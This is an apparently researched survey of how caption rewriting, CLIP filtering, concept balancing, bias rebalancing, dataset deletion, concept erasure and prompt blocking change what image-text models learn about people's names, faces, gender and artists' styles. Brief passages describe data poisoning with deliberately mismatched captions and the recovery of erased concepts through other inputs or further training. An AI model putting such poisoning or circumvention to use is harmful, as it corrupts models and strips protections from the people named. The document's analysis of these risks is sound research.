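The second caption reveals more about her than the original alt text did, because it adds her employer from the page title. It could also make her face easier for CLIP to learn. When the caption mentions the crane, CLIP is less likely to associate her name with the crane and more likely to associate it with the rest of the image, including her face. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows from the way contrastive training distributes credit among words.

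Tencent's rule would tend to keep the names of people the captioner can recognise and of anyone wearing a legible name badge. The CLIP filter probably also favours names that the filtering model has already learned. Tencent's rule may still remove many celebrities' names, depending on how readily the captioner identifies faces. In an earlier test, GPT-4o refused most requests to do so.

Stone and colleagues ran the clearest test of changing captions alone. They trained CLIP-type models on the same images with either the alt text or the new captions, and checked how often the right picture came up first in a search using a written description.

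| Training captions | Short descriptions (COCO) | Detailed descriptions (DOCCI) |
|---|---|---|
| Alt text | 47.8% | 53.5% |
| Rewritten captions | 46.5% | 75.6% |

The new captions greatly improved results when the description was detailed but made them slightly worse when it was short. The benefit of rewriting therefore depends on whether people will use the model with text that resembles the new captions.

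In another comparison, on 100 million images, the researchers withheld the alt text and page titles from the captioner. Retrieval with detailed descriptions fell only from 90.3% to 89.3%, but with short ones it fell from 39.2% to 31.5%. They call the loss slight, although the second drop is about a fifth of the original score. These scores don't show whether names are preserved, because the test descriptions cover what is visible in ordinary scenes, and a model that couldn't identify any actor in its training data could still score well.

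Their model was worse than OpenAI's CLIP at naming objects, scoring 68.4% on ImageNet compared with CLIP's 76.2%. Its score rose to 79.1% when the researchers used images labelled with detailed categories for half of the training data. These results agree with Apple's finding that a model can use a specific word only if that word was in its training text, although OpenAI trained CLIP on different pictures.

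Giving the captioner the alt text also doesn't guarantee that the resulting model learns the words in it. In the Apple experiment, captions written using alt text raised the share of objects named correctly from 27.3% to 39.0%. Training on the unedited alt text alongside synthetic captions gave 66.2%. The captioner may have discarded useful words, or those words may have had less influence inside a long description. A developer who checks that the new captions keep a name would therefore also have to check what the model learned from it.

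### Repeated captions and copying

Changing captions can also affect whether a generator copies individual training images. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues found that captions were about as important a cause of copying as duplicate images, which researchers had mostly blamed until then. Copying was common in models trained with captions and often absent in models trained without them.

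The reason may be that a diffusion model relies on the caption when heavy noise hides the picture. If a caption appears with only one picture, the model can lower its error by memorising that picture and reproducing it whenever that caption appears. When the same caption appears with many different pictures, reproducing any one of them would usually be wrong.

Somepalli and colleagues reduced the copying of training images by varying the text during training, for example by giving each image several captions or changing some of the words at random. When an image's captions vary, no single phrase reliably leads the model to reproduce it.

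Ordinary recaptioning could reduce copying or increase it. Suppose a press photograph appears on fifty websites with fifty different alt texts. A captioner that works from the picture alone, with no randomness, would write the same caption fifty times, and repeating a picture with the same text encourages copying. Writing a different caption for each copy would discourage it. Captioners that also read the alt text fall in between, since their input varies from site to site.

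Somepalli and colleagues' remedy makes a generator less likely to reproduce a particular photograph, but it does not necessarily stop the generator from learning a person's face. Varied captions may even help it learn a film star's face if they all contain the star's name. A person who does not want to be drawn at all would also need their name removed from the captions.

### Deliberately mismatched captions

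People can also write false captions on purpose to change what a model learns. In studies of data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in training data, researchers have changed what image generators draw for a word by pairing that word with pictures of something else. If enough pictures of cats carry the caption "dog", a prompt for a dog may produce a cat. Artists have considered such methods as a defence against imitation, and other people could use them to attach a person's name to degrading pictures.

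This is strong evidence that captions cause associations rather than merely reflect them, because the mismatch exists only in the planted data. Accidental errors should have the same effect if there are enough of them.

Recaptioning offers some protection against wrong alt text. A captioner that uses only the image will describe a cat as a cat even if the alt text calls it a dog. One that also uses the alt text can reject that obvious mismatch, but it can't easily detect that a portrait of an unfamiliar woman carries another woman's name.

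### Does recaptioning reduce bias?

Rewriting captions should bring some improvement, because a captioner that describes only what is visible has no reason to use insults, search terms or words from a crime report. Girrbach and colleagues had a model write new descriptions for LAION-400M. Crime words were rare in these descriptions, but still more common for men than for women.

Captioners could also correct the habit of mentioning gender mainly when it is unusual. In the earlier example of 1,000 pictures of mechanics, women made up 17.6% of all the pictures but only about 9% of those whose captions did not state a gender. If a captioner stated gender for 90% of the women and 90% of the men, the remaining captions would cover about 18 women and 82 men, which matches the share of women in all the pictures.

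But the captioner may also use the word "mechanic" more often for men than for women. Suppose it uses the word for 80% of the men and only 40% of the women, and calls the others "a person in overalls". The captions that say "mechanic" and leave out gender would then describe about seven women and 66 men. Women's share would be back to about 10%, even though the captioner treats gender words equally. These rates are invented, but they show how bias in labeling occupations can cancel the improvement.

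The captioner may have learned such assumptions from web captions or from human annotators. If the caption writers and annotators mentioned ethnicity mostly when someone was not white, the captioner could repeat the pattern across hundreds of millions of images, including those whose original alt text did not include ethnicity.

Even a method that makes captions more accurate could reproduce the old habit of labelling people's gender when it is treated as an exception. In Wang and colleagues' RICO system, an image generator draws a picture from each caption. GPT-4o then compares this picture with the original and revises the caption to remove the differences. Two rounds of this raised the captions' accuracy on one test from 42% to 59%. But suppose the caption says only "an engineer at a desk" and the generator draws a man. If the original shows a woman, GPT-4o may add "female" to correct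 the difference. There is no such difference to prompt it to add "male" if the original shows a man. The generator's bias could thus determine whose gender the captions mention. Wang and colleagues' accuracy tests might not reveal this, since both captions would be correct.

Checking the text alone is not enough either. Changpinyo and colleagues looked at how words such as "woman", "asian" and "young" occurred with other words in Conceptual 12M and found no large biases. This method cannot show whether captions with "engineer" mostly accompany pictures of men, because a caption that leaves out gender reads the same whether the picture shows a man or a woman.

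In *All I Want for Christmas is a Better Alt Text* (2025), a developer who had used GPT-4o to rewrite a caption dataset lists what remained to be checked, starting with whether the rewriting had measurably removed bias. The developer built a tool for checking the data, and one of its four metrics is the CLIP score. It helps find captions that do not fit their pictures, but it is a poor measure of bias. If CLIP associates "engineer" with men, it may give a correct caption a lower score when the engineer pictured is a woman.

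No published experiment through 2026 seems to isolate the effect of recaptioning on identity or social bias. Such an experiment would train two generators with the same design on the same pictures, one with alt text and the other with rewritten captions. Researchers could then compare which people each generator draws by name and how many women each draws for "engineer". Stone and colleagues, and Lai and colleagues, trained matched pairs of models like this but tested them on objects and scenes.

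Developers could do a partial check with far less work by counting how often each occupation word accompanies women and men in the new captions before training a model. Girrbach and colleagues did this for the original captions, and their counts predicted much of the variation in gender bias between words in CLIP models. If the new captions associate "engineer" with men as strongly as the old ones did, there is little reason to expect a less biased model.

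## Experiments that filter or rebalance image-text pairs

Developers can also change which image-text pairs a model trains on without editing the captions. They drop pairs that look useless or harmful, or keep fewer pairs about common subjects. Most do this to improve accuracy or remove explicit images, but it also changes how often particular groups and names appear in the training data.

### Whom CLIP filtering leaves out

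Hong and colleagues ran CLIP filtering on the small version of CommonPool to find out whose pictures it removes, using a cut-off that kept 30% of the pairs. For each group, they calculated a pass rate, the share of its pairs that the filter kept.

The researchers first searched the captions for identity words, leaving out "black" and "white" because these mostly described clothes. Pass rates ranged from about 30% to 70%. "Gay", "lesbian", "transgender", "homosexual", "Christian" and "Latinx" were near the bottom of that range. Captions that mentioned women passed 61% of the time.

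The filter probably removes captions about gay and transgender people more often than comparable text. Their 30% pass rate is no worse than the average for the whole pool, but that average includes many captions in languages that OpenAI's CLIP hardly learned. The search terms used to find these captions were English, and English captions passed 48% of the time. Pornography might be part of the reason, because it dominates the captions for some of these terms, and a string of keywords often describes a picture badly. Hong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

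They also looked for ordinary words whose pass rate depended on the gender mentioned beside them. "Technology", "career" and "person" passed more often beside a word for men, and "queen" and "valentines" beside a word for women, with gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. This pattern would be expected if CLIP gives higher scores to pairs that fit a stereotype. But the researchers picked the words with the widest gaps, and some may occur in little more than 100 captions, where chance could produce a gap of 10 points.

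For the pictures, they ran Amazon's face-analysis program on 100,000 images and kept the roughly 11,000 that showed exactly one face. The pool had 142 male faces for every 100 female ones. After filtering, there were 164. Put differently, the share of female faces fell from about 41% to 38%. The gap depended on age:

| Estimated age | Pass rate, female faces | Pass rate, male faces |
|---|---|---|
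| 0–9 | 28% | 23% |
| 10–19 | 24% | 23% |
| 40–49 | 20% | 28% |
| 50–59 | 24% | 28% |
| 60–69 | 22% | 28% |

The difference for people in their forties is the most reliable, because it comes from 348 women and 799 men. The oldest group has only 54 women and the youngest only 105 boys, so those differences could easily be due to chance.

The researchers estimated race by comparing CLIP's vectors for these faces with its vectors for people who had stated their own race. Faces grouped as Asian passed the filter least often, followed by White, Latino and Black faces. Hong and colleagues argue that the filter tends to shrink groups that are already small, which they call exclusion amplification. Their results for gender fit this claim, but their results for race don't, because White faces made up about two-thirds of the sample but passed less often than Black and Latino ones.

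Language made a much larger difference. English accounted for 35.5% of the captions before filtering and, with a pass rate of 48%, would make up about 57% afterwards. No other common language had a pass rate above 35%. Data from web servers in Western countries also generally passed at higher rates, but among the countries shown, India had the highest rate (43%) and Japan the lowest (10%). This suggests that much of the apparent preference for Western countries is a preference for English. When the researchers looked only at English captions, the regional gaps shrank and sometimes disappeared.

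The filter's effect on names may depend more on the type of website than on the country. Stock-photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any category, and social networks had one of the lowest, at about 15%. Stock-photo captions usually describe a type of person, such as "smiling businesswoman in office", and leave out the model's name. If social networks supply more captions that name private individuals, the filter would shift the data from names towards types. Hong and colleagues did not count names, so this is a guess.

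They also caution that pass rates do not prove that CLIP's scores depend on the group itself, because pictures of one group may come from websites with better alt text. They trained no models on the filtered data, so they measured how the mix of people changed but not how much a model's behaviour would change with it.

### Removing explicit images and duplicates

*DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. The filter was applied only to the images, but it also changed the mix of words in the captions. "Woman" became 14% less frequent, and "man" only 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have dropped to about 48% of their combined total. For some prompts, models trained on the filtered data also produced fewer images of women than models trained on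 the unfiltered data.

OpenAI suggested two explanations. The web may show women in sexualised pictures more often than men, or the filter's classifiers may have been more likely to flag women. In either case, the filter would remove more pictures of women, including some that could have taught the model what a female chief executive looks like.

To correct this, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. It then gave each remaining picture the weight

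$$w=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{filtered}\mid\text{image})}$$

If the classifier puts the probability of "unfiltered" at 0.8, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the picture counts four times as much in training. This extra weight on pictures that resemble the removed ones compensates for the removal. The classifier had to be fairly crude, because a very accurate one would have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of picture the filter removed.

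With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" returned to within about 1% of their original values, and the model's output became more like that of a model trained on unfiltered data. But reweighting can only restore the original proportions, so if 90% of the engineers in the unfiltered data were men, a perfect correction would bring the model back to 90%.

Removing near-duplicate images can have a similar side effect. Slyman (2024), in *FairDeDup*, examined CLIP-type models trained on LAION-400M after a program had removed images with nearly the same content. Accuracy on general tests barely changed, but the gaps between men and women grew. For skin tone and age, some gaps grew and others shrank. Slyman proposes a method that takes groups such as women into account when choosing which images to remove.

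### Capping common names and words

In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) reconstructed OpenAI's method for choosing CLIP's training pairs, which used a list of queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. At Meta, they applied the method to Common Crawl and called the result MetaCLIP.

Their list of 500,000 concepts has four parts. About half are single words from the English Wikipedia. The rest are 100,646 pairs of words that tend to occur together, 86,654 entries from the dictionary database WordNet, and the titles of 61,235 frequently viewed Wikipedia articles. A program discards every caption that contains none of these concepts, which removes about half of the English ones. It then counts the matches for each concept. If a concept has *n* matches, it selects each of its captions with probability

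$$p=\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n}\right)$$

where *t* is 20,000. Concepts with fewer matches than that keep all their captions.

In the pool of 1.6 billion pairs, Kunta Kinte, the main character of the novel Roots, had 201 matches. Compare him with an invented film star who has 400,000:

| Name | Captions in the pool | Probability of selection by name | Captions selected by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film star | 400,000 | 5% | 20,000 |
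| Kunta Kinte | 201 | 100% | 201 |

Before balancing, the star has about 2,000 times as many captions as Kunta Kinte. Afterwards, the ratio is about 100.

The limit is looser than it seems, because a caption stays if any one of its concepts selects it. For a caption with several concepts, the probability of staying is

$$P=1-\prod_i\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n_i}\right)\right)$$

Suppose a caption places the film star in Spokane, a city with about 53,000 matches. The caption has a 38% chance of being selected for "Spokane" and a 5% chance for the star's name, so its overall chance of staying is 41%. If it also contains a rare word, it always stays. The star could therefore end up with far more than 20,000 captions. So could "photo", which had 54 million matches, because the procedure limits only how many captions are selected for each word, not how many contain it. Xu and colleagues nevertheless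 write that only 20,000 captions with "photo" remain.

This rule doesn't use the picture, so it could help Berit Halloway whether or not CLIP recognizes her face. Her full name would not be on the list, but "Berit" might well be, since a word needs only 100 occurrences in the English Wikipedia. If fewer than 20,000 captions contain it, all of them stay, including hers. For an engineer with a more common name, such as Mary, whether her caption stays would depend more on the other words in it.

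A person's name therefore counts as a concept only if it is on the list. Xu and colleagues chose the Wikipedia titles using page views on 26 randomly chosen days. If someone has no widely read article, their full name doesn't protect a caption from being filtered out, and no cap applies to the name. The researchers also tried building the list from the most frequent terms in the captions, but it picked up misspellings and poor writing, and it appeared to work less well. In the Wikipedia-based list, however, 114,000 of the 500,000 concepts matched no captions.

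Balancing made the model more accurate overall, even though it removed three-quarters of the matched pairs. None of the tests involved people's names. The closest substitutes are tests with other specific names, such as bird species and car models:

| Training data | Everyday objects (ImageNet) | Bird species | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 400 million pairs | 65.5% | 63.4% | 70.7% |
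| All matched pairs, 1.6 billion | 61.9% | 50.8% | 77.0% |

The model became much better at naming birds and worse at naming cars, possibly because balancing removed many captions for common car models but kept those for rare birds. If balancing affects people's names similarly, it would help a model learn obscure people but help less with famous ones, or even make the model worse at recognizing them. MetaCLIP named fewer celebrities than OpenAI's CLIP in the test by Rubab and colleagues, but its developers had also blurred the faces in its training data, so that result is weak evidence about the effect of balancing.

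A cap of 20,000 is also too high to prevent a model from learning a famous name. Verma and colleagues' estimates imply that about 900 captions with a celebrity's name were enough for Stable Diffusion 1.1 to draw that person recognisably. Even if the number is several times higher for another model, the film star's captions would easily exceed it.

Balancing seems to reduce label noise. Annotators rated from 1 to 5 how well the text described the picture in 100 random pairs from each dataset. The average was 4.41 with balancing and 3.72 without it. Balancing is most likely to remove captions that contain only generic words, which often describe the picture poorly.

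Xu and colleagues later raised the threshold *t* to 170,000 for a dataset of 2.5 billion pairs, to keep rare concepts at 6% of all matches. *Meta CLIP 2* extends the method to 329 languages, each with its own list and threshold. The program calculates the share of English matches that belong to concepts below the English threshold, then finds the threshold for each other language that gives the same share.

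A single threshold would hardly limit anything in a language with few captions. Suppose the threshold is 170,000 for English and 2,000 for a much smaller language. If a singer appeared in 30,000 captions in each, her name would select all of them in English but only one in 15 in the smaller language. Whether a person is famous enough to have captions removed therefore depends on the language. Unlike the original MetaCLIP, this approach also does not discard non-English text wholesale. The basic rule is still used for specialised data too. *MicroCLIP* (Ruan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied it with a threshold of 5,000 to balance microscope images.

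### Balancing gender and occupation

Capping the number of captions that contain "engineer" at 20,000 does little to weaken the word's association with men. If 90% of the images captioned with that word show men, a random sample of them will also show about 90% men. To change that proportion, a developer has to account for both occupation and gender.

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They distinguish representation bias, which means that a group is too rare or too common in the data as a whole, from association bias, which means that a word such as "engineer" goes with one group more often than with another. An invented set of 1,000 pictures of people shows the difference:

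| | Men | Women | Engineers among men | Engineers among women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 600 | 400 | 60 (10%) | 10 (2.5%) |
| Remove 200 men at random | 400 | 400 | 40 (10%) | 10 (2.5%) |
| Remove 50 male engineers and 150 other men | 400 | 400 | 10 (2.5%) | 10 (2.5%) |

Removing pictures of men at random corrects the representation bias but leaves the association bias at 7.5 percentage points. The method in the last row corrects both but removes most of the pictures of engineers.

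Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' method, Multi-Modal Moment Matching, finds a probability *q* of keeping each pair so that two averages come as close to zero as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]\approx 0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\approx 0$$

Here *s* is 1 if the pair shows or mentions a woman, π is the desired share of women, and *y* is 1 if the pair shows or mentions an engineer. The first condition corrects representation, and the second corrects association. In the invented example, *q* is 1 for every woman, 1/6 for male engineers and about 0.72 for other men. The real method handles many groups and occupations at once and keeps the probabilities as even as possible.

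The researchers detected gender and occupation separately in the image and the caption, because either can supply information the other lacks. In one of their examples, the image classifier detected a woman but no occupation, while the caption contained the phrase "a male doctor". Combining such signals into a single label can hide a correlation visible in the text alone.

Researchers trained more than 150 models on English alt text and images from the web, most of them CLIP models that saw up to a billion pairs each. Balancing the data removed about 10% of the pairs. To measure representation bias, they checked whether a model matched "man" more closely than "woman" to 8,000 pictures from ImageNet, most of which show no people. Balancing reduced this bias toward "man". Switching to balanced data for only the last 10% of training also reduced it substantially, but switching back to the original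 data undid much of the improvement just as quickly.

Association bias responded more slowly. It depended on how much of the training used balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A developer who wants to weaken the link between "engineer" and men therefore can't rely on a short round of corrective training at the end. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend using balanced data from the start.

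They also trained two models of a newer type, SigLIP, on image-text pairs that had passed a quality filter. They showed each model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which of them had a particular occupation. The table gives the difference between how often the model chose each gender, for the occupation with the largest difference:

| Source of the test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
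|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

On FairFace, a difference of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time. After balancing, it still did so about 65% of the time for the most skewed occupation. Balancing reduced the difference in every test, but never by more than 28%.

Balancing made the CLIP models slightly better at classifying objects and worse at matching pictures with captions. It had removed pictures of people in particular, which are rare in object tests but make up more than 40% of one common retrieval test. The SigLIP models showed no such loss. Their accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of pictures for which one of the top five captions was correct rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. Because the data and the model type both changed, it is unclear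 which prevented the loss. The balanced models also remained about as good at telling men from women, so they had not become less biased by ignoring gender.

### Why indirect cues remain

Balancing can almost remove a correlation from the labels without removing it from the model. In a demonstration of their method, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reduced the strongest correlation between gender and any occupation from 0.259 to 0.003. Bias in the SigLIP models fell far less, although these models come from a different run, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

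One explanation is that a model can learn the association indirectly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of pilots. Even if half of the pilots in the data are women, the model could still associate "pilot" with men because cockpits look like machinery, and other pictures may connect machinery with men.

Deleting explicit labels has the same weakness. If a developer removed "woman" and "female" from every caption, the name "Berit" would still indicate Halloway's gender. If the developer removed names too, the image would still show her face and clothes, and the model could learn which occupations appear beside similar pictures. These cues are also useful for legitimate tasks, so removing all of them would damage the model.

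Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to block such routes by also removing correlations between gender and about 40 objects suggested by a language model, including briefcases, tools, helmets and sewing machines. This further reduced the general preference for one gender in some of the models, but it left gender and occupations more strongly associated than balancing without the objects did. The researchers think the extra conditions competed with the original ones because no selection of pairs could satisfy them all.

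Few experiments have filtered captions to change what a model learns about particular people, but work on text-only language models offers an analogy. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about biological threats before training. The models resisted extensive later attempts to teach them this knowledge, but could still use it when a prompt supplied it. Similarly, a vision-language model that never trained on Halloway's name might be unable to name her, yet still match her face to a captioned photograph supplied by a user. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues tagged harmful text instead of only removing it, so that a model could recognise such text and avoid producing it. Developers could tag degrading captions in the same way. However, neither experiment tested faces or names, and a face offers many more indirect cues than a missing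 document does.

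## Released systems: names removed from data and names blocked afterwards

After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, users soon complained that artists' and celebrities' names no longer worked in prompts. People had often added "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to version 1 prompts to get something like his fantasy paintings, but the phrase did very little in version 2. Some users suspected that the company had deleted his work from the training data, but its founder, Emad Mostaque, said it had not.

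### Why names stopped working in Stable Diffusion 2

The company had changed both the training data and the text encoder. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Mostaque said the company had filtered out sexually explicit images because an open model should not be able to draw both children and pornography. He blamed the loss of names on the switch from OpenAI's CLIP to OpenCLIP, a text encoder developed by LAION. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," he wrote. Fortune (2022) also attributed the loss of explicit images to the filter and the loss of names to the encoding.

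A text encoder can weaken a name's effect on generated images even if every picture stays in the training data. Suppose the undisclosed captions used to train OpenAI's encoder mentioned Rutkowski often. The encoder might then place his name close to "dragon", "oil painting" and the names of similar painters, and the generator could approximate his style from what it had learned from all these painters' pictures. An encoder that had hardly seen his name might place it near other Polish surnames instead. The generator would have to learn his style from the pictures whose captions name him, and there may be too few of those.

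The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* gives the same explanation, and adds that every other artist's name had stopped working too. But version 2.1, at least, imitated Georges Seurat well when Somepalli and colleagues tested it. Mostaque's remark about LAION is also too broad, because Webster and Furon found that a CLIP model of the type Stable Diffusion 2 uses had learned many well-known people's names from LAION's English captions.

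The filter may also have contributed. Stability AI's model card gives a cut-off of 0.1 on LAION's detector for unsafe images and describes it as conservative. If the score is read as a probability, the filter would drop a picture that the detector rated 85% likely to be harmless. It could easily remove a photo of an actress in a low-cut evening dress or a fantasy painting of a half-dressed warrior.

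Stability AI released version 2.1 in December. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company says that 2.1 differs from 2.0 in having more data, more training and a less restrictive filter, and that many old prompts work again. Both versions use OpenCLIP, so the encoder alone cannot explain why those prompts failed in 2.0. The company does not say how many of them contained names.

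| Version | Text encoder | Explicit images in the data | Rutkowski's name in a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | OpenAI's CLIP | Kept | Worked |
| 2.0 | OpenCLIP | Strict filter | Little effect |
| 2.1 | OpenCLIP | Looser filter | Little effect |

For Rutkowski, the encoder is the better explanation, because loosening the filter did not bring his style back. But this is not proof, because the versions also differ in training time and data. A cleaner test would train a model with version 1's encoder on version 2's filtered pictures.

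Mostaque hoped the switch would give the company more control, since LAION's captions are public. He thought it might also let artists opt out later. Fortune reports that he was less keen to discuss whether the company wanted to avoid lawsuits. He said users who missed the names could fine-tune the model to put them back.

### Pony Diffusion and its style codes

PurpleSmartAI deliberately removed artists' names from the text used to train version 6 (V6) of its open image generator, Pony Diffusion. The generator began among fans of the cartoon My Little Pony and now covers many kinds of illustration. The company trained V6 on about 2.6 million images and filtered them through an opt-in and opt-out programme.

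In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, the company's founder, AstraliteHeart, says the model should encourage creativity and not copy other people's styles. AstraliteHeart concedes that this puts the model at a disadvantage, because an artist's name in a prompt tends to improve the picture's quality and keep its subject consistent, and V6's written descriptions of style were a poor substitute.

V6 still learned from the artists' pictures. It sometimes draws something resembling a signature in the corner, which PurpleSmartAI calls a training issue. Deleting an artist's name from a caption does not remove the signature from the image. V6 may therefore have learned many artists' styles without learning a word for any of them.

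Users soon found another way to get those styles. Equestria Daily's *The AI Warnings Continue* (2024) describes add-on files called LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), which people trained on a few dozen pictures by one artist. The My Little Pony fan site knew of about 25 artists whose styles others had copied this way. Most had stopped drawing ponies, but a few were still active, and some readers said they could hardly tell the copies from the artists' own work. Impostors had already sent the site fake submissions.

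A LoRA is cheap because it leaves the model's weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If *W* is a table of *d* × *d* weights, the corrected version is

$$W'=W+BA$$

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. With *d* = 1,000 and *r* = 8, the add-on has 16,000 numbers to learn for that table instead of a million.

The success of these add-ons does not show that V6 had already learned the styles. A LoRA might attach a label to a style the model had learned without a name, or it might teach the style from scratch. One way to find out would be to compare how many pictures a LoRA needs for artists whose work was in the training data and for artists who had opted out. If both groups needed the same number, the add-ons would probably be teaching the styles from scratch.

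Some users also report that certain meaningless strings of letters produce consistent styles in V6, and suspect that the strings encode artists' names. AstraliteHeart mentions disappointing results from "more advanced techniques" for managing style in V6 but doesn't describe them. A consistent style is weak evidence of a hidden label, because any odd string changes the encoded prompt and may happen to produce the same style each time.

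For version 7, the developer openly put style codes in the captions, and *Captioning and prompting primer for V7* explains how. The team trained a network to recognise which artist had made a picture, so that it would turn pictures in similar styles into similar vectors. It then sorted the training images into 2,048 groups by these vectors and dropped the groups with too little variety, leaving about 1,800. It added the nearest group's code, such as "style_cluster_430", to every caption. Users can type a code to request the shared look of a group of artists, which the team calls a superartist.

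Artists' names were thus useful for making the codes even though the generator never trained on them. A code could still represent mostly one artist, depending on who is in the group. The developer selected about ten million images for training, or roughly 5,600 per group, and Verma and colleagues estimated that a model needs only a few hundred images to imitate an artist. If a prolific artist supplied 4,000 of the 5,600, the code would work much like that artist's name.

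The primer states that no single artist's style can be replicated but reports no test of this. An earlier update, *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow*, acknowledged that the groups still needed work to avoid closely mimicking existing artists. The developer could check by generating pictures with each code and running the artist-recognition network on them. A code would fail if the network matched nearly all of its pictures to the same artist.

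In *Long path to V7 and beyond*, the developer reports that the codes had a limited effect and that some ordinary words overpowered them. "Portrait", for example, produced a photographic look whatever style the user asked for. The developer suspects insufficient training, problems in the data and the switch from CLIP to T5, a text encoder trained only on text, but several experiments did not establish the cause. As with Stable Diffusion 2, changing the encoder may have altered the effect of labels in the captions.

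The list of artists' names to delete mistakenly included some cartoon characters' names, which the developer wanted to keep, so the team had to correct the list.

### Deleting entries from LAION

Developers who train on LAION's datasets depend partly on what LAION agrees to remove. LAION's *FAQ* offers a form for people in the European Union who find their name and picture in a dataset. If LAION can verify the request, it deletes the entry from the copies it controls and from future releases. It cannot delete entries from older releases that other people share.

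LAION does not regard an entry as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, if the alt text contains someone's name but the picture does not show them. This is a narrow reading, since the law covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Under LAION's rule, a picture captioned "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" that shows somebody else would stay in the dataset, although it could lead a model to associate her name with the wrong face.

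Artists have less chance of getting an entry removed. LAION answers copyright requests by citing exceptions in EU and German law that allow researchers to mine text and data. It refers people who want a picture taken off the web to the site that hosts it. A painter whose name appears beside her painting rather than her face would probably not qualify under the privacy rule either. PurpleSmartAI offers a more generous opt-out programme, but does so by choice and only for its own models.

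Berit Halloway would qualify, because her headshot shows her. But if three websites had copies of it, she would have to find three entries. She would still have had to do this with Re-LAION-5B, the 2024 re-release, because its main purpose was to remove links to child sexual abuse material.

None of these deletions changes a model that has already trained on the data. Training adjusts the model's weights θ in many small steps:

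$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla L_k(\theta_k)$$

Here $L_k$ is the error on the examples in step *k*, the gradient $\nabla L_k$ shows how to change the weights to reduce it, and η sets the step size. After training, the model works from its final weights and does not look anything up in the dataset.

A developer also can't simply reverse the training step that included Halloway's photograph, because every later step started from weights that it had changed. The sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without the photograph. That costs about as much as the original training, and people who downloaded the old model can keep using it.

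### Erasing a name from a trained model

Researchers have looked for cheaper ways to make a trained model forget a person, a style or an object. They call this concept erasure. One well-known approach for diffusion models starts with two copies of the generator. One copy stays as it is, and the other learns to respond to the unwanted name *c* with the prediction

$$\varepsilon(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\mu\left[\varepsilon(z_t,t,c)-\varepsilon(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

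where every ε comes from the unchanged copy and μ sets the strength. The bracket is the difference that the name makes, the same quantity that classifier-free guidance exaggerates. Here it has a minus sign, so the retrained copy learns to move away from whatever the name used to suggest. This takes far less computing than training a new generator.

The method can affect names that nobody chose to erase. The two spellings of Thandiwe Newton's first name have almost the same vector, so erasing one would probably weaken the other. That would help her, but the same effect could make the model worse at reproducing the work of painters whose styles resemble the erased painter's.

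Concept erasure also mainly breaks the link between a name and what it stands for. A model that no longer responds to the name may still have the weights that produce the face or the brushwork. Researchers testing such models have recovered supposedly deleted concepts with other inputs or with brief further training.

### Blocking names in a service

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can block a prompt before it reaches the model, or check the picture before the user sees it. When OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 in 2023, it declined requests for public figures by name and for pictures in the style of a living artist. In March 2025, OpenAI changed its policy for GPT-4o's image generator to allow pictures of adult public figures, who could opt out. It continued to refuse requests for the styles of living artists.

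OpenAI did not have to change any captions to make that decision, and could reverse it just as easily. Public figures who relied on the 2023 rule lost its protection when the company changed its mind.

Midjourney made a different choice. The Decoder reports that version 6 of its image generator had a tool that described a user's picture and suggested artists with a matching style. Artists objected that this encouraged people to put artists' names in prompts.

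A list of blocked names does little to protect private people. Halloway would not be on it, and the generator probably could not draw her from her name anyway. She is at greater risk from someone who uploads her photograph and asks for an altered version. To prevent that, a company needs rules about uploaded pictures of real people, whether or not the prompt names them.

Blocking may even require a model that can recognise faces. If a user requests a fake photograph of a president by description rather than by name, the company's system has to recognise the president in the finished picture to block it. Removing every politician's name from all training data would make that check harder to build.

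### What a few new photographs can restore

These controls also differ in who decides and how long they last.

| Control | Who decides | Cost | Can new pictures bring the name back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing names from captions before training | The developer | Low for a new model, high if it means retraining | Yes, if users can train the model further |
| Deleting entries from LAION | LAION, at a person's request | Low, but existing models stay the same | Yes, if users can train the model further |
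| Concept erasure | Whoever controls the weights | Moderate | Yes, often with little training |
| Blocking in a hosted service | The company that runs it | Low per request, but permanent upkeep | Only if the service accepts such pictures |

Public weights make the biggest difference, because once people can download a model, they can train an add-on for it, and the developer cannot take the model back. Mostaque said of Stable Diffusion that adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it. A hosted service can refuse uploads and further training, but its users have to trust the company to keep doing so.

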